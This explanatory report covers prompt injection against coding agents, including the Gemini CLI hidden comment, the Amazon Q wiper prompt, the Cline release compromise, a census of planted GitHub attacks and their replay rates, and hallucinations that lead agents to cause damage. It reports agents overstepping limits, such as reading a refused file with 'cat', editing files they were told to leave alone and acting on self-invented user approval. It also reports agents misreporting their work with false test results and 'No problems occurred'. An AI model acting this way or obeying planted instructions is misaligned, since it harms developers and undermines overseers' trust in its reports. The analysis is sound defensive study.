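This was a confused deputy attack. The attacker didn't have the token, but the workflow running the agent did. The bug report gave the agent a legitimate reason to read the issue, and the attacker used the hidden comment to try to turn the agent's privileges against the project.

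The public evidence covers only the first two stages. Nakibly and Babo recorded the planted text and say that the project's agents receive issues in raw form, but they don't report that an agent obeyed the text or that the token leaked. They also replayed the issue offline with five models and simulated tools, judging only each model's first response, and none carried out the hidden instruction. Issue #28575 is therefore a documented attempt at prompt injection, with no evidence that it caused an unsafe action. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, and the hidden text was still there on 10 November 2026, so an agent could still read it.

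### Cases near the boundary

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce something its safety training taught it to refuse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user. A jailbreak that a developer types into their own agent isn't prompt injection as defined here, because the agent is following the person it works for. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection techniques, instead defines injection by whether the attacker's text overrides a trusted instruction from the application or the user. By that test, a customer who overrides a translation tool's rules to make it write code has performed an injection.

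Security specialists disagree about whether "prompt injection" includes jailbreaking. Willison (2024), who coined the term, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Pillar Security, a security company, points out that two widely used risk catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include attacks that involved no third party.

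The TrustFall attack involves a third party but doesn't need the model. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* described it in May 2026. A malicious project includes a configuration file that defines an MCP server. When the developer opens the project and agrees to trust the folder, the harness starts that server as an ordinary program with the developer's full privileges. Adversa AI confirmed this behaviour in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that the program can read the developer's keys before the AI has done any reasoning.

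The attack skips the third and fourth stages, so it isn't prompt injection. No model mistakes text for an instruction, so even a model that resisted every injection would offer no protection. In a variant closer to prompt injection, the project's settings approve a particular tool call in advance, but the model still has to decide to make the call. If an attacker's text persuades the model to do so, that is prompt injection, and the call needs no further approval.

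Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, arguing that a developer who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration. Adversa AI doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there, but objects that Claude Code's dialog no longer mentions MCP servers, so developers don't know what they are accepting. In separate tests, Datadog Security Labs also found ways for a trusted project to run code in Codex and Claude Code before the developer's first prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute a similar flaw in Claude Code to the model's inability to separate instructions from data, but that explanation doesn't fit an attack that ran without any prompt.

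Similarly, only some attacks through poisoned dependencies, which are software packages containing malicious code, are prompt injection. If an agent installs a package and the package's code steals a key, the computer has run a malicious program, but the model hasn't followed an outsider's instruction. If the attacker writes instructions for agents in the package's description and an agent obeys them, that is prompt injection. Attackers can combine both methods. Liu and colleagues cite a study by the security company Snyk of agent skills, which are shared files of instructions for agents, in which 91% of the skills confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware.

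A request for a backdoor is harder to classify when the agent's job is to carry out requests. The owner of Kings_Herald, a small game bot, has a coding agent implement features that the bot's users suggest. One user asked for a new command that would also secretly award that user a million points. The request was hidden in the issue's raw text. If the user had made it openly, the agent might have treated all of it as a specification, because the owner had given users some authority to describe features.

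The secret award would still be an injection if the agent built it, because the owner's invitation to suggest features didn't cover cheating. Chang and colleagues argue more generally that the user's task and the system's policy limit any source's authority. If the owner had read the open request and told the agent to build all of it, the award would have been authorised. *SecPO* (2026), which studies how to train models against injection, avoids these cases by assuming that the agent already knows which parts of its input to trust. Coding agents that work from public requests often lack that information.

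Projects also hide notes for their own agents. In one project, AI workers post hidden comments to claim tasks so that other workers leave them alone. These notes look much like an attack in the raw text, but they aren't injections, because the project has authority over its own agents. It would be an injection if an outsider forged a note and an agent obeyed it. Nakibly and Babo found no attacker who had copied a project's real markers.

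Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if its author tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. This usually gives the same answer as asking who has authority, but not always. One project hides a line in its pull request template telling automated agents to add robot emojis to the title, so that maintainers can identify contributions written by machines. A contributor's agent that complies may be following the project's wishes instead of the contributor's, which makes the line a prompt injection under the definition used here, but Nakibly and Babo classify it as defensive. It also doesn't lead to an unsafe action, because the contributor had authorised the agent to write the title.

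## Prompt injection in real projects and in tests

Evidence about prompt injection comes in three kinds: incidents that caused damage, attacks that people planted in live projects (such as the Gemini CLI bug report), and demonstrations in which researchers attacked systems they controlled. Well-documented incidents are the rarest of the three. The most often quoted success rates come from demonstrations and hold only for the conditions the researchers chose.

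### The Amazon Q prompt

In July 2025 a hacker put a destructive prompt into Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to 404 Media, the prompt instructed an agent with file and shell access to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. By the hacker's account, reported in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker submitted a pull request on 13 July, received administrator credentials, and added the prompt, which Amazon shipped in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

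Press accounts disagree about the prompt's effect. The headline of Red Hot Cyber's *A hacker compromises Amazon Q* (2025) says that the prompt erased data from users' computers. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) calls the code a defective wiper meant as a message about security. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the attack affected no customer resources.

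In its security bulletin, AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, confirms that the attacker used an access token to commit the code, that the release process included it automatically, and that version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension delivered it to users' machines. AWS adds that a syntax error stopped the code from changing any customer environment. *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), specifies that the injected code ran when the extension started, but the error prevented it from successfully calling Amazon Q's command-line agent.

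The attacker's code ran, but the agent never received the prompt, so Red Hot Cyber's headline is wrong. The number of people exposed is less clear, because SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers the extension's whole history, not just version 1.84.0.

The case is also an unusual example of prompt injection. The attacker broke into the repository by conventional means and planted code that was supposed to call the agent directly. The agent would have received the prompt as a request, not as text in a document it was reading, so a model that ignored every instruction in outside documents might still have followed it.

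### The Cline release

The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached users. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. That version had about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

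Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published an attack on Cline's release process that started with the title of a GitHub issue. Cline ran a triage agent on new issues and put each title into the agent's prompt. The agent could run shell commands, so instructions in a title could make it install a package containing the attacker's code. That code could tamper with a build cache that the release workflow also used, and the release workflow held the token for publishing to npm. Cline fixed the vulnerability after Khan's post and tried to revoke its credentials, but one publishing token remained valid. Khan says somebody else found his test of the attack and used it against Cline.

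Prompt injection only gave the attacker access. An ordinary installation script harmed the people who installed the bad release, so the attacker did not need to inject prompts into those people's own agents. The damage was mild compared with what the same access allowed, because OpenClaw is not malware. A script that copied access keys would have reached the same machines.

### Searching GitHub for hidden instructions

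Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments to find out how often people plant such text. The search covered every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from a public archive going back to August 2025, which is incomplete but includes comments.

The researchers looked for hidden text because searching for suspicious phrases had worked badly. In a one-month trial with 3,721 phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or testing for it.

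Hidden text was common, appearing in 4.9 million items. A language model flagged 34,448 of these, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of those. Nakibly and Babo then compared the hidden text with each project's templates, because GitHub copies a template's invisible notes into every new issue or pull request. They removed 7,890 items whose hidden text came entirely from templates.

People reviewed the remaining 5,251 items one by one, looking at the full item, the repository and sometimes its code. They discarded more than half, leaving 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI. Only 43 of these were attacks. Another 1,519 came from projects coordinating their own agents, 374 were attempts to steer what an agent writes, and 345 were defensive notes.

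Manual review reduced the attack count from 1,019 to 43. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, and reviewers agreed with 32. They found the other 11 among items the model had classed as attempts to steer an agent's writing. Relying on the model's labels alone would have made the count more than twenty times too high and still missed a quarter of the real attacks. A second reviewer labelled 243 items without seeing the original labels, and the reviewers discussed their disagreements, but the paper gives no agreement score.

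Nakibly and Babo also checked the README files of the two million most-starred repositories. Four contained attacks, but there were only two distinct texts, each with a copy in a renamed repository. One contained an instruction for any language model reading the page to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other contained instructions for coding agents to carry out a long download and training sequence without asking the user for confirmation. They found no attacks in another 250,000 README files from newly created repositories.

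### Who the attackers were after

The 43 attacks fall into three groups by goal. The last column shows how many worked when Nakibly and Babo later replayed them on gpt-5.6-luna, a small, fast OpenAI model.

| Goal | Attacks | Example | Obeyed by gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | A fake update to the instructions of OpenAI's issue-labelling agent, telling it to contact an outside server and print environment variables | 4 |
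| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | An issue requiring any agent that works on it to star the author's repositories | 0 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A fake note telling Microsoft's triage classifier that an issue had already passed review | 4 |

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a particular agent run by the project, usually one that triages issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine, including the Gemini CLI bug report, named the target agent's real tools or output fields.

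One account filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories on a single day, so a quarter of the attacks counted are one person's attempt to collect stars and followers. Some of the others may be the work of security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack worked, and several targeted projects that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo excluded tests that were both labelled and harmless, but kept these because the services can receive real secrets.

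Many of the attacks also came from established accounts rather than throwaways. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted the attack.

### How often an agent would meet an attack

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million. For an agent that reads 10,000 items chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one is

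1 − (1 − 43/142,716,078)^10,000 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. At that rate, an agent would have to read around 2.3 million items before its chance of meeting an attack reached one half.

An agent's exposure depends on its project, however, because a triage agent reads every new issue in one project and attackers choose which projects to target. Gemini CLI had four attacks between 7 March and 19 August 2026, in issues numbered from 21573 to 28901. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the three attacks after the first came within about 7,300 items. That is roughly one attack per 2,400 items, more than a thousand times the overall rate. At that rate, an agent reading 10,000 items in the project would encounter about four attacks on average.

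Most projects in the census had no attacks. Gemini CLI is an extreme case, chosen here because it had so many. A developer whose agent reads only a private repository faces less risk from planted issues than the 0.3% suggests, since strangers can't open issues there. The average combines a very large number of agents that nobody is trying to attack with a few that attackers have studied.

When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item containing the hidden text.

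### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline, including the one in the Gemini CLI bug report. They tested three Claude models from Anthropic and two models from OpenAI, giving each a short prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted.

Four of the models never carried out a hidden instruction. The fifth, gpt-5.6-luna, carried out eight of the 43 (19%), one of them only in part. In one case it called an attacker's server, and in another it posted details of the host machine to another attacker's collector. Without the 11 copies of the bait issue, none of which worked, its rate would be eight in 32 (25%).

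Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against simulated triage agents.

A model that resisted all 43 attempts could still have a true attack success rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs and Claude Sonnet in 16, which blocked the attack but also left the issue untriaged. The test covered only the first response, so it would have missed a model that read a few files and then followed the injected instructions.

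Each model also received the same items with the hidden comments removed, and none carried out an attack, which confirms that the hidden text caused the eight successes. This doesn't show how well stripping comments would work in general, because the search covered only hidden text. Stripping comments would not affect an attack written in the visible part of an issue.

### Success rates in controlled tests

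The best-known figure from a laboratory test is much higher. In *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the coding tool Cursor ran commands matching the attacker's aim in 84.1% of cases in the most vulnerable of five test projects. The paper planted 314 malicious instructions in rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, covering 70 known attack techniques such as creating user accounts and collecting files. The lowest rate was 41.1%, for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of those projects.

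These figures are for mid-2025 tools, tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers had turned off approval prompts. The attacker's text was in a rule file, under a heading that called it a mandatory first step, and the standard request told the agent to refactor the code according to that file. The agent therefore had good reason to treat the file as instructions, which it would not have for a stranger's comment in a bug report.

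The framing made a large difference. In a smaller trial with 20 of the attacks, one version with weaker framing never succeeded and another succeeded once. Changing the developer's request mattered much less, and at least 15 of the 20 attacks worked with every wording the researchers tried.

In a newer test, reported in *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the developer's instructions. They took 20 real repositories and planted code that would send a system file to an outside server. They then asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to do four ordinary jobs, varying the wording of the request and the standing instructions across 1,920 runs. Again, the agent could act without approval.

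The planted material was executable code in build and test files and contained no message to the model, so running it isn't prompt injection. The results are still relevant to injection because they show when an agent runs a stranger's code without inspecting it.

| Job | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
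| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Attacks succeeded more than five times as often when the developer asked for a test run as when they asked for a bug fix. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 4.5, which doesn't match the paper's figures. The agent usually opened the planted file in both of the riskier jobs, installation and test runs. During installation it tended to check the file for faults, but during a test run it treated the file as something to use.

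The developer's wording had a much smaller effect. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with a plain request, 26.5% with a vague one full of typing errors, and 20.5% with a very short, underspecified one. Only the short request differed significantly from the plain one, and only narrowly (p = 0.036, uncorrected for comparing three styles). Zhu and colleagues had also picked these styles because they stood out in a preliminary trial on part of the same benchmark, so a difference was more likely to appear.

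The paper gives two incompatible explanations for the effect of short requests. In one passage, the agent explores the project more thoroughly and finds the planted files, but in another it does less work and stops before reaching them. The second explanation fits the data better, because the agent completed 54.7% of tasks after a short request and 62.3% after a plain one. The share of tasks it completed without triggering the attack was also slightly lower after short requests, so writing shorter requests would be a poor defence.

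This largely agrees with the 2025 result that wording matters little. A difference of five percentage points would be too small to detect in a trial of 20 attacks.

The choice of harness seems to matter more. With no added instructions, attacks succeeded in 22.6% of runs when GPT-5.4 worked in Codex and in 7.7% when the same model worked in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%. But the published results show no completed tasks in those 610 Claude Code runs, so either the agent was failing at its work or the measurement was faulty. If the agent failed before running the tests, it couldn't have triggered code hidden in them, which could explain the low rate.

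Other researchers have attacked agents in working systems. Nakibly and Babo cite demonstrations that stole credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents through pull request titles and issue comments, and one that leaked private repositories through a public issue. They also cite GitInject, a test framework that reproduced 11 attacks in live GitHub workflows using models from four providers. These demonstrations prove that injected text can lead agents to cause damage in real products, but they don't measure how often attackers do this.

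### Is the risk small because attacks are rare?

The census supports a fairly relaxed view of prompt injection in real projects. About one in 3.3 million items was an attack, some of the attacks were probably research, and four of five current models resisted all of them. The monthly number of attacks also did not rise over the four months of complete data. Nakibly and Babo found 15 in June, 11 of them the bait issues, then five, eight and four in the next three months.

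The census count is a minimum, because it left out visible text, commit messages, source code and rule files, and nobody checked by hand the millions of hidden texts that the first model dismissed. The one-month phrase search wasn't restricted to hidden text and left only seven candidates after review. That is weak evidence that the census didn't miss much, since the search could find only familiar wording.

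Another reply is that the attacks people find are the crude ones. Many of the 43 contain phrases such as "system override", which a model may have learned to recognise. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell suspect that models resist familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones. If they are right, the replay is a poor guide to how models would handle a careful attacker. Nine of the 43 show some care, since they used the target's own vocabulary, but there is no evidence that the search missed a more skilled group.

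Successful attacks may also go unreported, because victims never notice them or companies keep quiet. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the Amazon Q hacker wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and that AWS failed the test. A company that is slow to publicise a failed attack has even less reason to publicise a successful one.

This argument is plausible, but it can't be used to estimate the number of hidden victims, and taken too far it would make any lack of known victims count as evidence of hidden ones. Attackers also gain little from stolen credentials until they use them, and that use often leaves traces. For example, people outside Cline could notice the unauthorised release on npm without seeing the triage agent's log. If many attacks had succeeded, there would probably be more cases like that one, though quiet copying of private code could go unnoticed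 for much longer.

The stronger objection to the relaxed view is that a rate per item counts every issue equally, while the damage depends on what the agent reading it can reach. One successful injection at Cline was enough to put unwanted software into a package with thousands of downloads. Present evidence suggests that planted GitHub issues are a minor danger to a developer working in a private repository. But a maintainer who runs a small model on every issue in a famous project, where the model can reach a publishing token, should expect attacks and expect some to work.

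## Hallucination: how an invented fact becomes a command

A coding agent can hallucinate without making any statement. For example, the command `mv report.txt archive/` only makes sense if a folder called `archive` exists. If neither the context nor the real environment supports that assumption, the command meets the definition of a hallucination.

This definition excludes lucky guesses. If the model makes up the folder name `archive` and that folder happens to exist, the environment supports the command. The definition also excludes errors copied from an outdated README, because the context supported the agent's action.

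Theorists sometimes define hallucination by the training data instead. Under the framework used in *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The framework has no separate notion of truth and covers only text that a model generates without a prompt. This definition would work badly for coding agents. A command can correctly use a folder that the developer created this morning, even though that folder appears in no training data. The name `archive` probably appears in many training documents, but that doesn't mean the folder exists on the developer's machine.

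A hallucination causes an unsafe action only if the action depended on it. For example, an agent might get an author's name wrong in a summary and then delete the wrong folder because it quoted a path incorrectly. The wrong name did not cause the deletion. A useful test is whether the agent would have made the same tool call with the correct fact in its context.

### What agents invent

The simplest things agents invent are packages and functions. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, one commenter describes an agent that runs `cargo add` with the name of a Rust package it has invented, and then runs `cargo build`. Normally `cargo add` fails, but if an attacker has registered the name, `cargo build` can run the attacker's code.

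Surge AI reports that Gemini, while working on the Python astronomy library Astropy, wrote that it had reviewed a file whose writer class inherited from `core.BaseWriter`. Gemini had never seen the relevant code, and `BaseWriter` did not exist.

An agent can also invent the state of files and systems. In *Gemini coding's problem*, a forum user describes asking an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro where to start reading the code for a feature. The agent looked at the filenames in a folder, read none of the files, and made up an answer. This is harmless in a reading guide but dangerous if the agent assumes from the filename that `old_auth.py` is unused and deletes it.

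Some agents invent the result of an earlier step. In _When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh*t Up_, therealjhuber asked Claude for a handoff document with no hallucinations. Claude wrote that a command had returned a long run of consecutive integers, when it had returned an empty list. It corrected the error on rereading. Earlier, the developer had made a decision because of a security incident that Claude had invented.

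An agent can also invent a limit on what a command affects. Suppose it runs `git clean -fdx` to remove build files, assuming that this spares the `.env` file where the developer keeps passwords. With those options, git also deletes files it has been told to ignore, which usually include `.env`. Mistakes in syntax are harder to classify. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a user reports that a drive was wiped, and the agent later blamed `rmdir /s /q \`, which targets the root of the drive. That explanation doesn't show whether the model had assumed something false about the command or just produced the wrong string.

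Finally, an agent can hallucinate permission. Suppose a developer writes, "We should probably reset the staging database at some point." Twenty steps later the agent resets it and adds, "as you approved", though the developer never approved it. If the agent had reset the database without assuming it had approval, the developer would have lost the same data, but the cause would have been overeagerness. Telling the two causes apart usually requires some text in which the model mentions the permission.

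### Why models guess instead of checking

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training produces these errors even when the training data contains none. They treat hallucinations as a special case of the errors any learning system makes, and show that training objectives would lead a model to generate some. The result doesn't depend on next-word prediction and also applies to models that reason or search before answering.

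The paper reports that three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A model can't work out a dissertation title from a general rule, but it can easily write one that sounds right. Much of what an agent needs to know in a private project is similarly arbitrary, such as the name of a company's backup server, which can't be deduced from the way other companies name theirs.

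Kalai and colleagues also blame the way people grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always better. If the test deducted half a point for a wrong answer, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 points, and abstaining would be better.

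An agent can look things up, which a model taking a test often can't. Listing a folder takes one harmless tool call. But something has to prompt the model to make that call, and a guessed folder name is ordinary text in the context, just like one copied from a directory listing. Unless the model represents its own uncertainty well and acts on it, it has no reason to check one name and not the other.

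Guessing also works often. In the Astropy example, Gemini named the right class and method without having seen either. Surge AI suspects that Gemini had some knowledge of the project from its training data. An agent that guesses correctly finishes sooner than one that checks, so a developer who sees only the finished work may well prefer the agent that guesses until it gets something wrong.

Telling the model not to invent things has limited value, as the handoff document shows. In *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad* (2026), another developer reported fabricated work from Gemini models even though a project file prohibited simulated output. Much of the detail in that report comes from a post-mortem that the agent wrote about itself, so it is weak evidence of what happened. Still, it is reasonable to expect such instructions to fail, because they forbid a wrong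 answer without supplying the missing fact.

### From a missing fact to damage

Suppose a developer asks an agent to reset the test database. The project's code reads the database's address from an environment variable whose value isn't in the agent's context, so the context doesn't show which database the variable points to.

The model assumes the most likely answer, that the variable points to the test database, although it could print the address first to check. It then produces `npm run db:reset`, a valid command that the project defines, and the harness runs it. The variable points to a database that the whole team shares, and the command empties it.

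The error then spreads to later steps. The command prints a correct message that the reset is complete, and the harness adds it to the context. The agent reports that the test database is clean, then loads sample data into the shared one. Nothing in the context now contradicts the original assumption, and several messages appear to confirm it. In the Astropy case, too, the agent's later edits built on the invented class.

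Hallucinations are often most dangerous when they produce a command that works. If an agent calls a nonexistent function, the error message gives it a chance to correct itself. A Hacker News commenter describes this cycle of broken code, error and repair as part of what coding agents automate. The reset command, however, produces no error, because the database exists and the agent has permission to empty it.

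Agents also often miss the damage. Zhong and colleagues studied reports of file misuse by agents, whatever the cause. When the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

### The missing folder in Gemini CLI

The best-known case of this kind involved Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which summarises a Mashable report, Gupta described himself as a curious product manager rather than a developer. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 21 July 2025, and Gupta published an account of it four days later.

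Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder he was working in, which he used for experiments, and move all its files to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.

In AI Incident Database's retelling, *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the `mkdir` command that should have created the folder failed, and the agent continued as though it had worked. Some retellings say the agent moved the files one at a time, but the passages of Gupta's account that Hacker News commenters quoted show a single command, `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, in which the asterisk stands for every file. According to Gupta, Windows treats a nonexistent destination as a new file name, so the command gave every file the same name in turn, and each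 file replaced the one before.

Suppose the folder had contained three files, `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`. If Gupta's explanation is right, this is what would have happened:

| Step | What the agent took for granted | What actually existed |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir` runs | An empty new folder | No new folder |
| `move` reaches `a.txt` | The folder holds `a.txt` | One file called "anuraag_xyz project", with the contents of `a.txt` |
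| `move` reaches `b.txt` | The folder holds two files | The same file name, now with the contents of `b.txt`; `a.txt` is lost |
| `move` reaches `c.txt` | The folder holds all three files | The same file name, now with the contents of `c.txt`; `a.txt` and `b.txt` are lost |

The agent never checked whether the folder existed before moving anything into it. When Gupta couldn't find the folder, he asked the agent to reverse the move. It searched, found nothing and told him it had lost his data.

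Commenters dispute that the command overwrote files, but they disagree about what it would have done instead. Gupta warned readers that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had written the technical analysis with the help of AI. One Hacker News commenter replied that `move` stops with an error when told to put several files into one, in which case the command would have overwritten nothing. A commenter in *Another AI fail*, on a different forum, also expected an error. Another Hacker News commenter claimed that Windows creates the missing folder when it moves several files, which would have left them all intact.

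Another objection is that if each file had replaced the last, one file called "anuraag_xyz project" should have remained. A commenter in frontpage's copy of the discussion examined the output that Gupta published and found no trace of that file. Others suspected a problem with the sandbox. The new folder was supposed to sit beside the project folder, outside the area that the agent said it could search, which might explain why `mkdir` failed. One commenter guessed that the harness had deleted the files instead of moving them out.

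What the agent invented depends on which explanation is correct. If `mkdir` failed with an error that the agent could see, the agent hallucinated the folder. If the harness hid the error, the agent had some reason to think the command had worked, because `mkdir` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If Windows created the folder after all, the files may have survived next to the project, and the agent hallucinated when it announced that they were gone. In its confession, the agent said only that `mkdir` "likely failed silently", which doesn't settle the matter.

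The case is good evidence that an agent moved a user's files without checking the destination, but much weaker evidence that moving them to an invented folder destroyed them.

### How small error rates add up

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one session, so even a rare error has many chances to occur. Let *p* be the chance that any one step contains a hallucination, and *n* the number of steps. The chance that a step is free of hallucination is 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one hallucination is

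1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%. At the same error rate, it is 9.5% for a session of 20 steps and passes 50% at 139 steps. The 0.5% is illustrative, not measured.

Independence is a weak assumption because one hallucination tends to lead to others. Once the context contains a nonexistent class, the next ten edits may all rely on it. If hallucinations cluster like this, the same average error rate affects fewer sessions but does more damage in each. With sessions of 200 steps, an error rate of 0.5% per step could mean that every session contains exactly one hallucination, or that one session in 200 is wrong at every step and the rest are clean. The rate per step is therefore a poor guide to the risk per session unless we know how errors cluster.

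Error rates also differ between tasks. Suppose half of all sessions take place in familiar projects, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and half in unfamiliar ones, with a rate of 0.9%. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one hallucination is 18% in the familiar projects and 84% in the unfamiliar ones. The average is 51%, compared with 63% if every session had the average error rate of 0.5%.

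Most hallucinations do no lasting harm, because an error message exposes them or nothing important depends on them. If one in twenty hallucinations led to an unsafe action, and the steps were independent, the 63% would fall to about 5% of sessions. That would still be a serious problem for a developer who runs several sessions a day.

### Forgetting, bugs and false reports

An agent can forget an instruction without hallucinating. In 28 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, instructions had dropped out of the context when the harness shortened a long session. An agent that then edits a protected file may simply lack the rule against it. But forgetting can lead to hallucination. A Copilot user on Hacker News describes an agent that mangled a file, deleted it and promised to recreate it from memory, after too much of the original had left the context.

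An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context without relying on a false fact. Zhong and colleagues found agents that were refused permission to read a file with the built-in tool and then read it with the shell command `cat`, even though the refusal was still in the context. It would have been a hallucination if an agent had justified using `cat` by citing an exception that the developer never made.

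Bugs in the harness are a separate cause, but they can be hard to distinguish from hallucination. An undo button that restores an old version of a file over newer work involves no model output. Missing terminal output is harder to classify. In *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, a Cursor user reports that the agent repeated file moves that had already worked. The user wondered whether this happened because the terminal window in the chat sometimes showed nothing. If the harness never passed the results to the model, the model was wrong to conclude that the moves had failed, but the fix belongs in the harness.

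A harness bug and a hallucination can occur together. In *Antigravity bug*, a user accepted a set of changes in Google's coding tool Antigravity, and the agent reported that it had implemented the feature and that its tests were passing. According to the user, the tool had neither written the files nor run the tests. The failure to write the files looks like a harness bug. The agent hallucinated the test result unless the harness had given it a false one.

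A reasonable inference can also prove wrong. Suppose a README says that `make clean` removes only build files, but a colleague changed the command yesterday so that it also deletes downloaded data. An agent that reads the README and runs the command acts unsafely, but it hasn't hallucinated, because it had evidence for what the command would do. Anthropic's example of the agent that tried to cancel the job with the closest name is less clear. A similar name is some evidence that the job belonged to the user, though not much, and careful people could disagree about whether the agent hallucinated. An agent should check more thoroughly when a mistake would do more harm, but the potential harm doesn't change whether the evidence supported the inference.

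False reports written after the damage are often hallucinations, but they cannot have caused it. In one incident in the study by Al Hasan and Biswas, several failures occurred in a single session. In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform for running code on Cloudflare's servers. The developer told it to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting.

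The agent also imported a real package, `@aws-sdk/client-s3`, without checking that it would work on that platform, and the service crashed. If nothing in the context suggested that the package was compatible, the agent hallucinated the compatibility, and that hallucination caused the crash. The false report was the agent's claim that it had restored the configuration file.

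## Reported damage from hallucination

Developers often call any bad behaviour by an agent a hallucination, so the word in a report is weak evidence that the agent invented anything. This is the main objection to blaming hallucination for reported damage, and answering it requires checking what false fact the agent relied on in each report, whether the agent's context supported that fact, and whether the damage depended on it.

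A case is clear if the report identifies the false fact and gives no sign that anything supported it. It is doubtful if another explanation fits the account about as well, and mislabelled if something else caused the damage, even if the agent also made something up.

### Invented names and an unsuitable package

The most clear-cut hallucinations did little harm. In Claude Code issue #12364, an agent running Haiku, Anthropic's small model, kept getting the user's name wrong in the path to the home directory and tried to work on files in a folder that didn't exist. This was the only case in their dataset that Al Hasan and Biswas coded as an invented detail about the user's machine. File operations in a nonexistent folder normally fail, and the study describes no loss.

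In issue #8580, an agent called functions that didn't exist and queried database tables it had made up, without checking the list of real ones. The developer wrote in the issue's title that the agent also hadn't read the project's rule file. If that file named the real tables, the agent ignored information it could have used, but it still invented the names. A query to a missing table returns an error and changes no data, so the mistakes probably just wasted time.

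The Cloudflare Workers incident described earlier, issue #8549, was much more serious. The Amazon package that the agent hadn't checked crashed the live service with the error "DOMParser is not defined", because the code called a browser feature that the platform didn't provide. The developer needed an emergency rollback to restore the service. By the developer's account, the agent had declared the work complete and pushed the code before anyone verified it.

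The developer reports no evidence that the package was compatible, so by that account the case is a clear hallucination that caused damage. Al Hasan and Biswas use it to illustrate a different factor, agents configuring tools from general knowledge without examining the environment. Both descriptions can be correct, since a claim about a package can be true on most platforms but false on the one in this case.

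### Permission that nobody gave

Young describes Claude Code inventing messages from its user while running unattended in a loop to monitor a model's training. Between checks, it sent itself messages labelled as a human's and acted on them. Some contained instructions to change how it monitored the training, which it followed.

Nobody had authorised that change, so it was unsafe, though apparently minor. It also resulted directly from the hallucination, because the agent was carrying out a request it had just made up. Few other reports connect a hallucination to an unsafe action so closely.

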